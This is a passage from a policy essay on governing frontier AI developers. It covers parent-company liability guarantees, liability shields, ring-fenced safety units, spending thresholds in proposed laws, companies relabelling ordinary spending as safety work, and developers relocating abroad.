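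None of these proposals centres on a guarantee from the parent, although banking law has a precedent for one. If the parent in the example had to guarantee $4.8 billion of its subsidiary's damages, it would gain as much from the precaution as it would with insurance, without an insurer having to price the risk. Congress could cap the guarantee, as it did for guarantees of undercapitalised banks. The guarantee would fail if the same disaster ruined the parent, and it would not help with a start-up that has no parent.

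Some proposals would reduce liability instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if an approved private body certifies them. In 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would shield developers from civil liability in some catastrophes (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*). Insurance and guarantees that cover a developer's liability pay nothing where a law removes that liability.

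### Objections to transferring the tools

A safety unit in a separate company might lose touch with the models and engineers it studies, which is a good reason not to copy Oncor's ring-fence in full. A partial version could follow Britain's plan to let more services, but not more money, cross its ring-fence. The unit could stay inside the laboratory while an outside account held its budget and its head reported to independent directors. Financial rules would not remove the pressure its researchers face from working alongside people whose projects they might have to stop.

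Small companies could struggle with a fixed budget. A start-up that spent $150 million a year on training would meet the spending test in ARI's plan but could not meet a $500 million requirement. A percentage would be fairer, or a high threshold could exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for developers that, with their affiliates, earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a high threshold avoids pushing the market towards a few large companies. Thomas warns that established developers would want a threshold that suits them, so he would have the government supervisor set it.

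Thresholds also depend on careful drafting. The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as a company that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another company "through an intermediary". Read literally, this may exclude a parent that owns its developer directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but it could keep a rich parent's revenue and spending from counting toward the thresholds.

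Companies might also meet a safety budget only on paper. A developer that had to spend $500 million could relabel $300 million of ordinary work, such as customer support and spam filters, as safety work and spend only $200 million on real testing. Bank regulators have a similar problem with management fees. Jayapal's framework would require executives to sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury, which would make relabelling riskier for them. Examiners who checked whether the unit had completed particular tests would be harder to fool than auditors who checked its spending.

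The last common objection is that developers would move abroad. Whether moving would let them avoid the law depends on what triggers it. The California ballot measure covers only companies with substantial AI research in the state, so a developer might escape it by moving its researchers to Nevada. Thomas would stop US cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model unless the standards body had certified it. He admits determined individuals would get round this, but expects it to reach most business use, which accounts for most of the volume.

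A foreign parent would be harder to compel. The United States could keep the subsidiary's models off the US market, but a US regulator would probably need a foreign court's help to make the parent send money. The regulator could avoid that problem by requiring a deposit or an insurance policy in the United States before granting the licence.
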